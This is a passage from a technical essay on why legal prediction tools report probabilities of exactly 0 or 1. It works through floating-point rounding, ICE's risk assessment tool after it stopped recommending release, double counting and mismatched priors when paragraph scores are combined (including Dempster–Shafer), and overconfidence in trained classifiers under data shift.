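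Ordinary rounding produces a false 0 or 1 only for scores near the ends of the scale. A display with three decimals shows 0.000 for any score below 0.0005 and 1.000 for any score of 0.9995 or more. The stored value is still correct, and printing more digits shows it.

Rounding inside the calculation is harder to undo. Many models compute log-odds first and then convert them into a probability with the sigmoid function:

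p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)),

where x is the log-odds. A computer that works with 32-bit numbers keeps about seven significant digits. When x passes about 16.6, e^(−x) is too small to change the sum 1 + e^(−x), and the function returns exactly 1. The lower end behaves differently, because the format stores leading zeros cheaply as a power of two. It can hold 0.00000001 but has to round 0.99999999 to 1.

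| Where the rounding happens | Gives 1 above log-odds of | Gives 0 below log-odds of |
|---|---|---|
| Display in whole percentages | 5.3 | −5.3 |
| Display with three decimals | 7.6 | −7.6 |
| Score stored in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI hardware | 6.2 | about −90 |
| 32-bit sigmoid | 16.6 | about −90 |
| 64-bit sigmoid | 36.7 | about −710 |

Comparing the numbers of exact zeros and ones helps identify the cause. Rounding for display produces both at equally extreme scores, but number formats produce exact ones at much less extreme scores than exact zeros. If a stored file has hundreds of exact zeros and no exact ones, limited precision in the sigmoid is an unlikely cause, and a missing value is a better guess. A model that multiplies many small probabilities can also reach an exact 0, so the tester also needs to know how the system combines its evidence.

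A tester can check for rounding in the calculation by requesting the log-odds, or the probability of the opposite outcome computed directly. At log-odds of 20, a 32-bit system gives the probability of a violation as exactly 1, but it can still give the probability of no violation as 0.000000002. The second figure shows that rounding produced the exact 1, but it doesn't make the score believable. Log-odds of 20 are odds of about 485 million to 1, and the tester still has to find out how the model produced them.

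The 16-bit format is a more practical concern because it rounds every score above about 0.998 to exactly 1. A case with two chances in a thousand of going the other way then gets the same score as one with two in a billion.

### Zeros that the law justifies

A probability of exactly 0 can be correct when the law bars the decision-maker from choosing an outcome. If the maximum sentence for an offence is five years, a tool that predicts sentences may reasonably assign a probability of 0 to a ten-year term for that offence alone.

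Under a similar rule in American immigration law, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) must detain some of the people it arrests, including those with certain convictions and, with a few exceptions, those who already have a final removal order. *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020), a study of ICE's New York office, puts about 35% of the people in the 2013–2019 records in this category. The forecast probability that an ICE officer will release one of them can properly be 0.

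A zero set by a legal rule is correct only if the person was classified correctly. Suppose that 1% of the people in the mandatory category are there because officers misclassified them, and that 30% of those people would otherwise go free. If the mistakes are corrected, a person in that category has a 0.3% chance of release. A system should therefore record which legal rule produced the 0, so that the tester can check that the rule applies to each of these cases and that no case outside the rule has a 0 for the same reason.

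### A tool that could no longer recommend release

For most other people awaiting a decision on removal, ICE may choose between detention, bond and release. In 2013 it introduced the Risk Classification Assessment to help with that choice. The tool gives recommendations, not confidence scores, but its records show how a constant output can reveal a software setting.

The tool uses database records and interview answers to rate a person's danger to the public and risk of flight, each as low, medium or high. It then turns the two ratings into a recommendation. According to Koulish and Evans, it could originally recommend release, detention with a suggested bond, detention without bond, or referral to a supervisor. An officer agrees or disagrees with the recommendation, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

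ICE removed the bond recommendation from its risk assessment tool in February 2015 and the release recommendation on 5 June 2017. According to *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025), ICE also cut referrals to supervisors by two thirds when it made the second change. The tool then recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases.

The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) obtained records of the tool's outputs through a freedom of information lawsuit, and Hausman, then a doctoral candidate at Stanford, analysed them for a class action against ICE. Recommendations for bond disappeared from the data in about 2015, and recommendations for release in about 2017. The risk ratings continued to vary, and between June 2017 and September 2019 the tool still rated 322 people in the New York office's cases as low on both risks. The constant recommendation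 therefore had to come from the final step. Any system that stores intermediate scores can be checked in the same way, by comparing those scores with its final output.

The judge's *Opinion & Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (Hellerstein, 2020) gives Hausman's figures for the office's final decisions.

| Final decision in New York | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 |
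|---|---|---|
| Released, all cases | 16% | under 2% |
| Given bond, all cases | 13% | under 0.1% |
| Released, low on both risks | 348 of 874 (40%) | 9 of 322 (3%) |
| Given bond, low on both risks | 61 of 874 (7%) | 3 of 322 (1%) |

Published accounts disagree about the low-risk group. The original complaint, which The Intercept published as *ACLU Complaint Against ICE for Running Rigged Detainee Release Algorithm* (2020), reported a fall from 47% to 3%. When the case settled, the plaintiffs' lawyers reported a fall from 47% to 4% in The Bronx Defenders' *Settlement Secures Right to Consideration of Release for People Arrested by ICE* (2022). The figures differ because the 47% includes people given bond, while the 3% matches the count of releases alone. Counting both releases and bonds in both periods gives 47% and 4%, and counting only releases gives 40% and 3%.

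ICE denied having a policy of refusing release. One of its New York officials told the court that 2,108 of 2,477 arrests in the 2019 fiscal year involved people with a conviction or pending charges, and that officers still considered each case individually. A uniform set of cases can produce a constant output, and a tester should always consider that explanation. But it fits badly here, because ICE's own tool had rated the 322 people as low risk and the office detained 310 of them without bond. The plaintiffs also pointed out that the share of the office's arrests involving people without convictions rose from 13% in 2016 to 36% in 2019, which should have increased releases.

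The software change caused only part of the fall. Koulish and Evans found that bond had almost vanished in New York by 2016, when one person received it. Hausman compared ICE decisions just before and just after the June 2017 change, so that slower trends would matter less. Releases, including those on bond, fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. ICE also changed the flight-risk scores in the same update, and Hausman could not separate the effect of the new scores from that of losing the release option. A tester therefore needs a list of everything that changed in a new version, and needs the version number to be stored with each output, as ICE did.

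Officers' agreement with the tool would have been a misleading measure of how well it worked. ICE judged the tool partly by how often supervisors overrode it. For people rated a low risk to public safety in New York, Koulish and Evans report that overrides rose from about 15% in February 2017 to almost 40% in May, then dropped quickly in June, when the tool stopped recommending release. By that measure, the tool improved in the same month that it lost an option. The plaintiffs said that the New York office then departed from recommendations to detain in fewer than 1% of cases. An agreement rate above 99% would look like strong validation to anyone who had not checked how many different recommendations the tool still made.

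On 31 March 2020, Judge Hellerstein issued a preliminary injunction against the New York office. It barred the office from applying stricter release practices than those in use before 6 June 2017, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*. In his later written opinion, Hellerstein found a clear and substantial likelihood that the plaintiffs could prove the no-release policy existed, but this was not a final finding that it did. ICE appealed and then withdrew the appeal. In a March 2022 settlement, it agreed to consider release in every covered case, document each assessment and report data to the plaintiffs' lawyers.

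The release rate stayed near zero. From the settlement to February 2025, the office released 0.8% of people and set bond for 0.4%, according to court figures reported by Newsday. On 7 August 2025, Hellerstein ordered ICE to comply and to work out a plan with the organisations that had sued, City Limits reported. The order also extends the monitoring period by one day for every day ICE fails to comply, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*.

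## Extreme values caused by combining evidence

Software that works as designed can also produce extreme scores. Many systems score each part of a case file separately, then combine the scores with a formula. If the formula treats related facts as independent evidence, or starts from the wrong probability, it can turn moderate scores into a probability near 0 or 1.

In Saka's work at JudicialMind on the 1,000 Strasbourg cases, one version of the system multiplied the evidence from about 25 paragraphs per case, and 96% of the cases came out with a 0.000 probability of violation. Its AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.83 for a plain average of the paragraph scores. The zeros must have been tiny, differing numbers that were rounded to 0.000, since AUROC could not have been above about 0.54 if 96% of the scores had been identical.

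### From paragraph scores to one probability

Saka split the work between a reader and a formula. The reader scores each paragraph of facts from 0 to 1 for how strongly it points to a violation. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did this for 200 cases and were told to use the whole range and not to bunch their scores around 0.5. A simple word-based program scored all 1,000 cases. It was trained on 9,000 earlier cases, in which every paragraph was labeled with its case's outcome, even if the paragraph had little to do with that outcome.

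The formula works only on the numbers. Write b for the base rate, which was 0.898 in the training cases, and p₁ to p_K for the scores of a file's K paragraphs. Then

odds of a violation = b/(1 − b) × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LR_K,

where LR_i = [p_i/(1 − p_i)] ÷ [b/(1 − b)].

This is Bayes' rule with one likelihood ratio per paragraph. If p_i is the probability of a violation given that paragraph alone, its odds already include the base rate, and dividing by the base-rate odds leaves only what the paragraph adds. In log-odds, the formula becomes

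log-odds of a violation = sum of the paragraphs' log-odds − (K − 1) × log-odds of b.

The base rate is added once, as the starting point, and subtracted K times. Subtracting a shared prior (the probability before any evidence) is standard. *Evidence as Opinions of Experts* (2013) divides it out once when combining two opinions. *Distributed Gaussian Processes* (2015) describes the Bayesian committee machine, a method for pooling M statistical models that divides the prior out M − 1 times. The subtraction is correct only if every score started from that prior.

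### A case with nine paragraphs

Saka applies the formula to one case. An elderly man had a child with a married woman and saw the child regularly until the mother wanted to move the child abroad. The national courts dismissed his paternity claim because he filed it too late, without considering why he had delayed or what was best for the child. The European Court found a violation.

Claude Opus 4.8 gave the whole case a 70% chance of violation. It scored the nine paragraphs between 0.56 and 0.97, and the three highest scores went to the last three, which describe the courts' refusal to consider the man's circumstances. The odds of the base rate are 8.80, which gives these likelihood ratios:

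| Paragraph score | Number of paragraphs | Odds | Likelihood ratio (odds ÷ 8.80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 1 | 1.27 | 0.14 |
| 0.58 | 1 | 1.38 | 0.16 |
| 0.70 | 2 | 2.33 | 0.27 |
| 0.81 | 1 | 4.26 | 0.48 |
| 0.91 | 1 | 10.11 | 1.15 |
| 0.92 | 1 | 11.50 | 1.31 |
| 0.97 | 2 | 32.33 | 3.67 |

The nine ratios multiply to 0.0156. Multiplying by the starting odds of 8.80 gives final odds of 0.137, or a probability of 0.121. Every paragraph scored above 0.5, but the formula gives a violation only a 12% chance. A paragraph helps the applicant only if it scores above 0.898, so five of the nine count against him.

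### Counting the same fact many times

That result combines two faults, double counting and a mismatched prior, which are easier to separate in a simpler example. Suppose a file has 25 paragraphs that each score 0.70. With a base rate of 0.898, the formula puts the probability of a violation at about 3 in 10¹⁴. With an even prior (b = 0.5), it gives 0.9999999994, or one chance in 1.6 billion of no violation. Neither result is sensible when each paragraph only mildly favours the applicant. The prior determines whether the score is close to 0 or 1, but the score becomes this extreme only because the formula treats the paragraphs as 25 independent pieces of evidence.

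Independence here means that, among cases with the same outcome, knowing what one paragraph contains does not help predict the next. Court files rarely meet this condition, since their paragraphs describe the same events. Saka's language models also read all the facts of a case and scored every paragraph in the same answer, so a damning ninth paragraph may have raised the score of the third.

*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) cites an example from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which a man doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same newspaper to check it. The second copy adds no evidence. Two different newspapers relying on the same news agency report would add some, but less than two reporters working separately.

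Courts encountered this error long before they used software. In a Californian prosecution in the 1960s, the prosecutor multiplied the frequencies of several characteristics and told the jury that the odds were 1 in 12 million that another couple shared them all. According to Time's *Decisions*, the state's Supreme Court objected that no evidence supported the individual frequencies and that no one had shown the characteristics to be independent. If one man in ten has a beard and one in four has a moustache, multiplication gives one in 40 for both, but if nearly all bearded men also have moustaches, the true figure is close to one in ten. Despite these objections, Sullivan (1968), writing for the court in *People v. Collins*, found "no inherent incompatibility between the disciplines of law and mathematics".

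Naive Bayes classifiers, which classify text by multiplying a ratio for each word, have the same problem. Bennett's *Assessing the Calibration of Naive Bayes' Posterior Estimates* gives evidence that their probabilities approach 0 or 1 exponentially as documents get longer, because extra words do not always add information.

There is a rough way to work out how much related evidence is worth. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a formula for sources whose errors follow a normal distribution with equal variance and a correlation of ρ:

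equivalent number of independent sources = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

If ρ is 0.3, 25 paragraphs provide about as much evidence as three independent ones, and adding more paragraphs never raises that equivalent above 3.3. Nobody knows ρ for a Strasbourg file, and legal facts aren't normally distributed measurements, so the formula indicates only how large the overcount might be.

Shao and colleagues also tested whether language models double count when they combine reports themselves. In each of 2,976 artificial problems, two sources each gave three reports about a hidden yes-or-no fact, and each report was right 65% of the time. The prompt stated how strongly reports from the same source depended on each other. At a dependence of 0.3, three agreeing reports from one source were worth 1.702 independent reports. Claude Opus 5.5 weighted them as 1.700 and GPT-6.1 Sol as 1.702, but the smaller Claude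 Haiku 5.5 weighted them as 2.640. When the three reports were exact copies, worth one report in total, Haiku still weighted them as 2.914.

Telling the models to count each source once was not a safe remedy. It brought Haiku closer to the correct probability when the reports were copies, but further from it when they were independent. With independent reports, it also made the answers of Opus 5.5 and Sol worse, because it led them to discard real evidence. The best models can evidently handle dependence if someone tells them how large it is, but court files do not include that figure.

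### The mismatched prior

Double counting makes a score extreme, but dividing by the base-rate odds is why paragraphs that favour the applicant led to a prediction against him. This division is appropriate when a model scores an irrelevant paragraph at the base rate, 0.898. Claude Opus 4.8 did not score that way. It gave some background paragraphs in the paternity case scores of 0.56 and 0.58, which suggests that its neutral point was near 0.5.

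The formula therefore subtracts a base rate that the reader never included. The log-odds of the nine paragraphs add up to 15.4, and the formula subtracts eight times 2.18, or 17.4. This leaves log-odds of about −2, which correspond to a probability of 12%.

The mismatch also damages the ranking, because the amount subtracted grows with the length of the file. A file of 30 paragraphs that each score 0.75 has more evidence of a violation, and stronger evidence in each paragraph, than a file of ten paragraphs that each score 0.60. But the formula gives the longer file log-odds of −30.1 and the shorter one −15.5, so the longer file ranks far lower. If long files rank low regardless of their content, that could explain much of the fall in AUROC to 0.68.

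### Damping and averaging

Saka's remedy for saturation is damping, which multiplies each paragraph's contribution to the log-odds by a number λ below 1:

log-odds of a violation = log-odds of b + λ × (sum of the logarithms of the likelihood ratios).

A light version, with λ at about 0.74 for nine paragraphs, raises the paternity case only from 0.121 to 0.286. A stronger version sets λ to 1/√K for K paragraphs, so 25 paragraphs count as five. It raises the same case to 0.688, close to the model's own 0.70, and restores AUROC to about 0.81.

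Those results make damping look like a full cure. Repeating the calculation with an even prior, and on the file of 25 identical scores, shows that it isn't:

| Weight per paragraph (λ) | Paternity case, prior 0.898 | Paternity case, even prior | 25 × 0.70, prior 0.898 | 25 × 0.70, even prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no damping) | 0.121 | 0.9999998 | 3 in 10¹⁴ | 0.9999999994 |
| 1/√K | 0.688 | 0.994 | 0.011 | 0.986 |
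| 1/K | 0.847 | 0.847 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

With 25 paragraphs at 0.70 and the original prior, damping by 1/5 moves the score from almost 0 to 0.011. The system no longer reports zero, but it still confidently predicts the wrong outcome. The plausible 0.688 for the paternity case is partly luck, because double counting raises the score, the mismatched prior lowers it, and the two errors roughly cancel at λ = 1/3. Without the mismatch, the damped score is 0.994, which is far more confident than the model's prediction from the whole file.

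Taking the square root of the number of paragraphs also has no firm basis in how related the paragraphs are. Under the correlation formula, counting nine paragraphs as three is right if ρ is 0.25, counting 25 as five if ρ is about 0.17, and counting 100 as ten if ρ is about 0.09. The square root is therefore right at every length only if facts become less related as a file gets longer, and nothing suggests that they do.

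When λ is 1/K, the result is the average of the paragraphs' log-odds. The prior and the length of the file both cancel out, so the bottom row of the table has the same value under both priors. In *Raising the Baseline for High-Precision Text Classifiers*, Kołcz and Yih derive a length correction by a related argument that links naive Bayes to a method for pooling experts' opinions on a logarithmic scale.

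Saka's simplest alternative is the ordinary average of the scores, which is 0.791 for the paternity case. However, averaging does not accumulate evidence. If one paragraph describes torture and scores 0.97, and the other 24 are neutral at 0.5, the average is only 0.52. Still, averaging ranked the outcomes of Saka's cases about as well as more elaborate methods did.

### The effect on calibration

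The calibration results come from the 200-case sample, in which half the cases were violations. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time would score 0.25.

| Source of the probability | Claude Opus 4.8: ECE | Claude Opus 4.8: Brier | GPT-5.5: ECE | GPT-5.5: Brier |
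|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own estimate for the case | 0.158 | 0.197 | 0.205 | 0.207 |
| Average of its paragraph scores | 0.160 | 0.205 | 0.125 | 0.212 |
| Combination formulas | 0.457 | 0.451 | 0.463 | 0.453 |

The middle row uses the same paragraph scores as the bottom row, so its higher error comes from how the scores were combined, not from how the models read the paragraphs. Both models had almost the same error, close to the 0.5 that a program would get on this sample by always answering 0. The formulas did not improve the ranking either. GPT-5.5's AUROC fell from 0.851 to 0.783, although the margins of error overlap.

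Saka argues that the prior causes the errors because the formula puts the 89.8% base rate back into scores from an evenly split sample, "dragging posterior probabilities toward the majority class". This would produce too many confident predictions of a violation. The explanation is reasonable for a system that multiplies correct likelihood ratios by a prior of 0.898, which would score an average case in that sample too high.

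Saka was right to blame the prior but wrong about the direction of its effect. For a file of K paragraphs, the formula subtracts the base rate K − 1 times, so a higher base rate has no effect on a file with one paragraph and lowers the probability of a violation for any longer file. The paternity case fell to 0.121, and the 96% of cases at 0.000 also moved towards "no violation", the rare outcome. In commenting on the paternity case, Saka also notes that paragraphs below 0.898 count as evidence against a violation. The direction matters in practice because a developer who expected scores to be too high might lower them further.

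The odds formula's own share of the error is harder to determine, because the combined scores in the table also went through other methods, including Dempster–Shafer combination. For the full 1,000 cases, Saka reports a much milder result for the odds formula with the word-based program, an AUROC of 0.817 and a Brier score of 0.222. These cannot be the same scores as the ones that were 96% zeros, which would give a Brier score of at least 0.46 even if only half the cases were violations, and more if violations were more common. Small differences in how a developer sets up the formula apparently determine whether its results are poor or unusable.

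Averaging did not produce good probabilities on the full set either. Its Brier score was 0.111, which is worse than the 0.092 it would have scored by giving every case the base rate of 0.898.

### Dempster–Shafer combination

Some systems combine evidence with Dempster–Shafer theory, which allows part of the belief from each source to remain uncommitted. In a case with two possible outcomes, each source has one unit of belief, called mass, split among "violation", "no violation" and "either". The mass on "either" represents ignorance. Saka set it at 0.25 for every paragraph.

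Suppose two paragraphs both score 0.70, and the system divides the remaining 0.75 in proportion to the score. Each then puts 0.525 on "violation" and 0.225 on "no violation". Dempster's rule multiplies every mass from one paragraph by every mass from the other:

| | Second: violation (0.525) | Second: no violation (0.225) | Second: either (0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: violation (0.525) | violation 0.276 | contradiction 0.118 | violation 0.131 |
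| First: no violation (0.225) | contradiction 0.118 | no violation 0.051 | no violation 0.056 |
| First: either (0.25) | violation 0.131 | no violation 0.056 | either 0.063 |

The rule discards the two contradictions and rescales what is left so that it adds up to 1. That gives 0.705 for a violation, 0.214 for no violation and 0.082 for either. To get a single probability, the system splits the 0.082 equally between the two outcomes, a step called the pignistic transform. One paragraph alone gives a 65% probability of a violation, and the two together give about 75%.

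The increase from 65% to 75% is small, but the probability of a violation rises again with each identical paragraph and reaches 0.999995 after 25. The mass on "either", meant to keep the system cautious, falls from 25% to 8% after two paragraphs and to 0.3% after five. The calculation uses no base rate, so all of the excess comes from double counting. *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2013) notes that current versions of the theory allow the rule only for statistically independent sources.

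Dempster's rule may overstate confidence even when the sources are independent. Jøsang's *The Cumulative Rule for Belief Fusion* considers two sensors that watch a factory at different times and each assign 0.99 to "correct" and 0.01 to "either", which represents uncertainty. Twice as many observations should halve the uncertainty to about 0.005, but Dempster's rule cuts it to 0.0001.

The result can be even stranger when sources strongly disagree. In a murder example that Jøsang takes from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one witness assigns a probability of 0.99 to Peter and 0.01 to Paul, while the other assigns 0.99 to Mary and 0.01 to Paul. Combining these with Dempster's rule gives a probability of 1 that Paul is the murderer. Paul is the only suspect to whom both witnesses gave more than zero, so the rule discards every other combination as a contradiction and rescales the remaining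 0.0001 to 1. If each witness moves just 0.001 from their main suspect to the one they had ruled out, Paul's probability drops to about 5%. Cromwell's rule, which reserves 0 for contradictions, therefore applies to each source as well as to the final score.

With the word-based program's scores for the 1,000 cases, Dempster–Shafer combination had an AUROC of 0.541, barely better than guessing. Saka also looked at the cases in which the system committed to one of the two outcomes because a final filter had ruled out the other. Dempster–Shafer combination committed to an answer in only a small share of cases, and about three quarters of those answers were wrong. The odds formula was right in about 85% of the cases where it committed.

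In this set of cases, 89.8% are violations. Answering "no violation" on cases picked at random would therefore be wrong about nine times out of ten, so accuracy below 50% does not necessarily mean that the method ranks cases backwards. Accuracy of 85% is also unimpressive, because always answering "violation" would do better. But a user would give the most weight to the committed answers, and three quarters of them were wrong, which is enough to justify Saka's decision to remove the method.

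### Three tests for a combining formula

A tester can look for both faults without knowing a system's formula. The simplest way is to plot the scores against the number of paragraphs, using log-odds because extreme probabilities bunch together at the edge of an ordinary chart. If paragraphs typically score 0.70, each extra paragraph lowers the log-odds by about 1.3 under Saka's undamped formula, or raises them by about 0.8 if the prior is even. A steady slope doesn't prove a fault, since long files may contain stronger complaints, so the tester should also compare outcomes in short and long files. If the Court finds violations equally often in both, but the scores for the long files are a thousand times lower, the formula is responsible.

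Another test is to duplicate a paragraph. A copy contains no new information, so the score should not change. In the paternity case, adding one copy of a paragraph that scored 0.97 raises the undamped result from 0.121 to 0.335, and a second copy raises it to 0.650, which reverses the prediction. Copying the paragraph that scored 0.56 instead lowers the result from 0.121 to 0.019. More training data will not remove the problem. *Induction of Selective Bayesian Classifiers* (2013) describes a task with eight possible inputs that a naive Bayes classifier learns easily. When one redundant feature is added, the classifier gets one of the eight wrong, however many examples it is trained on.

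The best order is to duplicate the stored score first and then the text. Duplicating the score tests only the formula, whereas duplicating the text may also change a language model's scores for other paragraphs. A paraphrase is a harder test than a copy, because software that deletes exact duplicates will miss it. Splitting a long paragraph in two is also a useful test, since the outcome of a case shouldn't depend on paragraph breaks.

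The prior needs a separate test, in which the assumed base rate changes while the paragraph scores stay fixed. A higher base rate should make a violation more likely on the same evidence. In the paternity case, the undamped formula does the reverse, giving 0.987 with a base rate of 0.80, 0.121 with 0.898 and 0.0003 with 0.95. A result this sensitive to one setting would be unreliable even if it moved in the right direction.

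A developer can find the reader's neutral score by testing a file with no relevant facts, only dates and addresses. Its final score should equal the base rate. If a language model gives each of ten such paragraphs 0.5, Saka's formula returns about 3 in a billion instead of 0.898. The developer can correct this by dividing each paragraph's odds by the odds of the reader's neutral score and using the base rate only as the starting point. For the paternity case, that correction alone raises the undamped probability from 0.121 to 0.99999998, because it removes an error that had been offsetting the double counting.

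## Extreme probabilities from trained classifiers

A classifier that reads a whole case file at once needs no formula for combining paragraphs, but it can still assign a 99.9% probability to one outcome in a case that lawyers would call open. Developers train it on past cases with known outcomes, and the usual training method rewards extreme scores.

### From words to a probability

The simplest text classifiers give every word a weight and add up the weights of the words in the file:

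log-odds of a violation = w₀ + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

Here f₁ measures how often the first word in the vocabulary occurs, w₁ is its weight, and w₀ is a constant. Suppose w₀ is 0.5 and a file contains three vocabulary words, once each, with weights of 1.2, 1.5 and −0.8. The log-odds are 2.4, which the sigmoid function converts to a probability of 0.92. Saka's word-based program works roughly this way, with a vocabulary of 20,000 words and two-word phrases.

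Neural networks such as BERT, a language model that many legal classifiers build on, replace the word counts with several hundred numbers computed from the text. The last step is still a weighted sum that produces log-odds, which are then converted to a probability.

### Why training raises confidence

Training adjusts the classifier's weights to minimize the log loss. The loss for one case is −ln(q), where q is the probability the classifier gave to the outcome that occurred.

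| Probability given to the actual outcome | Loss | Fall in loss per unit of log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.01 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

A case scored at 0.99 is already classified correctly, but raising its score to 0.999 still cuts its loss by nine tenths. The last column equals 1 − q, which shrinks as the score rises but never reaches zero. A more extreme score therefore always lowers the loss on a correctly classified case.

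Log loss penalizes overconfidence when the classifier also makes mistakes. Suppose it cannot tell ten training cases apart, and eight of them ended in a violation. Scoring all ten at 0.8 gives an average loss of 0.50, while scoring them at 0.99 gives 0.93, because the loss on the two cases without a violation becomes very large. But if each file contains a surname or a town that appears nowhere else, training can use those words to tell the cases apart and move eight scores towards 1 and two towards 0. With no misses left, log loss keeps falling as the scores become more extreme, even though the surnames do not help predict the next case.

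In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) describe a 110-layer image classifier whose error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% late in training, while its log loss on those images got worse. A developer who watched only accuracy would have kept training. Guo and colleagues also found that a penalty on large weights kept improving calibration well after it stopped improving accuracy, although they did not claim to have proved what causes miscalibration.

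### Cases that a classifier can separate perfectly

Suppose the weights put every training case on the correct side of 0.5, and the case nearest the boundary has log-odds of 2 in favour of its actual outcome. Doubling all the weights doubles all the log-odds. The predicted probability of the actual outcome rises from 0.88 to 0.98 for the nearest case, and it rises for every other case too, so the total loss falls. Doubling the weights again raises the nearest case's probability to 0.9997. Scaling up the weights always lowers the loss further, so no finite weights minimise it.

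In practice, the weights stop growing when the developer stops the training. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proved that in a linear classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard method of changing weights in small steps, the weights grow in the long run with the logarithm of the number of steps. Ten times as many steps add about 2.3 to the log-odds of the training cases nearest the boundary, or roughly one more 9 in the score, and cases further away gain more. The number of 9s therefore depends partly on how long the classifier was trained.

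A linear classifier with more weights than training cases can normally separate those cases perfectly without any legal insight, even if their outcomes are shuffled at random. Saka's vocabulary would have been large enough for this if the program had learned from the 9,000 training cases as whole files. Instead, it learned from their roughly 200,000 individual paragraphs, and the training penalised large weights.

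*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) analyses how separation affects calibration when outcomes are partly random, as court outcomes are. If training runs to its limit, a calibration error remains however many cases there are, as long as the weights still outnumber them. Stopping at the right moment makes the error shrink towards zero as the number of cases grows. The proof assumes much tidier data than legal text, and its stopping point depends on the true weights, which nobody knows. Developers instead set some cases aside, called held-out cases, and stop training when the log loss on those begins to rise. A penalty on large weights has a similar effect.

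### Wording that tracks outcomes by accident

A few words may be enough to separate many cases. This happens when phrases leak the outcome, as in the employment tribunal summaries, and it can also result from how researchers put a data set together.

*Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (Santosh, Xu and colleagues, 2022) examined a widely used data set with about 7,000 training cases. The data set labelled about 2,600 of these "non-violation" even though they were inadmissible, meaning the Court had rejected them without examining the complaint. Almost all of the inadmissible cases opened with the same formulaic sentence giving the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer. In the other cases, this information was in a separate section that the data set left out. The inadmissible cases also had lower paragraph numbers.

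A classifier can therefore give these 2,600 cases a violation score near 0 after reading only the first line. As with leaked outcomes, such scores may look well calibrated on test cases from the same set but are meaningless for a draft application that opens the same way.

To find such cues, Santosh and colleagues listed the words that best predicted the outcome and asked an expert on the Court to pick out the legally irrelevant ones. They then trained the network to make those words hard to recover from its internal representation of the case. After this training, the passages that most influenced its predictions more closely matched those that experts considered relevant.

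Saka's cases come from a later collection without inadmissible complaints, but word counts are still quite predictive there. On the sample of 200, averaging the word-based program's paragraph scores gave an AUROC of 0.837, about the same as the two language models' own estimates. The language models may have relied on quite different features, but a high AUROC on these cases is weak evidence that a system has understood the complaint, since a program with no understanding does about as well.

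### Cases unlike the training cases

The sigmoid function turns any log-odds into a probability, and a standard classifier has no separate output for files unlike any in its training data. If a file contains no known words, the constant w₀ alone sets the score, which may well be high if most training cases were violations. An unusually long file can also get an extreme probability if the program counts every occurrence of a word. A word with a weight of 0.3 then moves an even case to 57% if it appears once and to 95% if it appears ten times.

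Laws and courts change, so today's cases may differ from the older ones a classifier was trained on. In *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Ovcharov (2026) trained four neural networks to predict whether a court granted a claim in full, in part or not at all. They were trained on Ukrainian civil and commercial decisions from 2008–2013 and tested on decisions from the same period and from 2022–2026, after Russia's full-scale invasion. The table gives macro-F1, the average F1 over the three outcomes, as a percentage.

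| Network trained on 2008–2013 | Tested on 2008–2013 | Tested on 2022–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General, smaller | 67.2 | 46.9 |
| General, larger | 68.2 | 41.0 |
| Legal, smaller | 49.1 | 37.9 |
| Legal, larger | 54.2 | 42.0 |

The larger general network lost the most, 27 points. Networks transferred better to older decisions than to newer ones. The smaller general network trained on 2022–2026 scored 69.3 on the oldest decisions, higher than on those from its own period. Ovcharov attributes this to new law mostly adding to old law, so that recent decisions contain both.

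The experiment measured accuracy but not confidence. A network whose accuracy falls this far becomes badly overconfident if its scores stay as high as before, but the scores might also fall. The direct evidence comes from image classifiers. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that calibration error rose for every model tested as the images became less like the training images, even after a standard correction of the scores.

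### A different mix of outcomes

A classifier's scores also include the base rate of its training cases. If the court in which people use it has another base rate, but violations and non-violations otherwise look the same as before, the correction is a single shift:

corrected log-odds = classifier's log-odds − log-odds of the training base rate + log-odds of the court's base rate.

If a classifier is trained on data in which 89.8% of cases are violations but used where only half are, a score of 0.95 should be 0.68, and 0.99 should be 0.92. The correction lowers the log-odds by 2.18 in every case. The difference in violation rates can therefore raise an even case to about 90%, but it cannot by itself raise one to 99.9%.

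Scores can also become too low. In an example in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), this happens when the outcome rises to 35% of cases and the scores stay the same. According to the guide, calibration generally deteriorates faster than accuracy when the data change. This makes sense when the mix of outcomes changes, because a constant shift makes every score wrong but changes the verdict only for cases near the cut-off. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) tested text classifiers on five non-legal data sets and varied the mix at random. Under the strongest changes, calibration error rose for every system on four of the sets. On the fifth, a word-frequency classifier's error stayed the same.

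Real courts rarely change in only one respect. *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (2026) concerns the compensation that the Strasbourg court awards for non-financial harm. Between the period used to select the models and the later test period, the share of cases with no award rose from 25.1% to 32.9%. The formula would raise a 10% chance of no award to 14%. But the share of cases with six or more applicants also rose, from 10.9% to 19.3%, as did the share with three or more violations. Cases with the same outcome no longer had the same mix of features, so the formula would correct only part of the error.

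### Legal studies from 2022 to 2024

The main experiments on the confidence of trained legal classifiers are a few years old and used networks far smaller than current language models, though some legal tools still rely on such networks.

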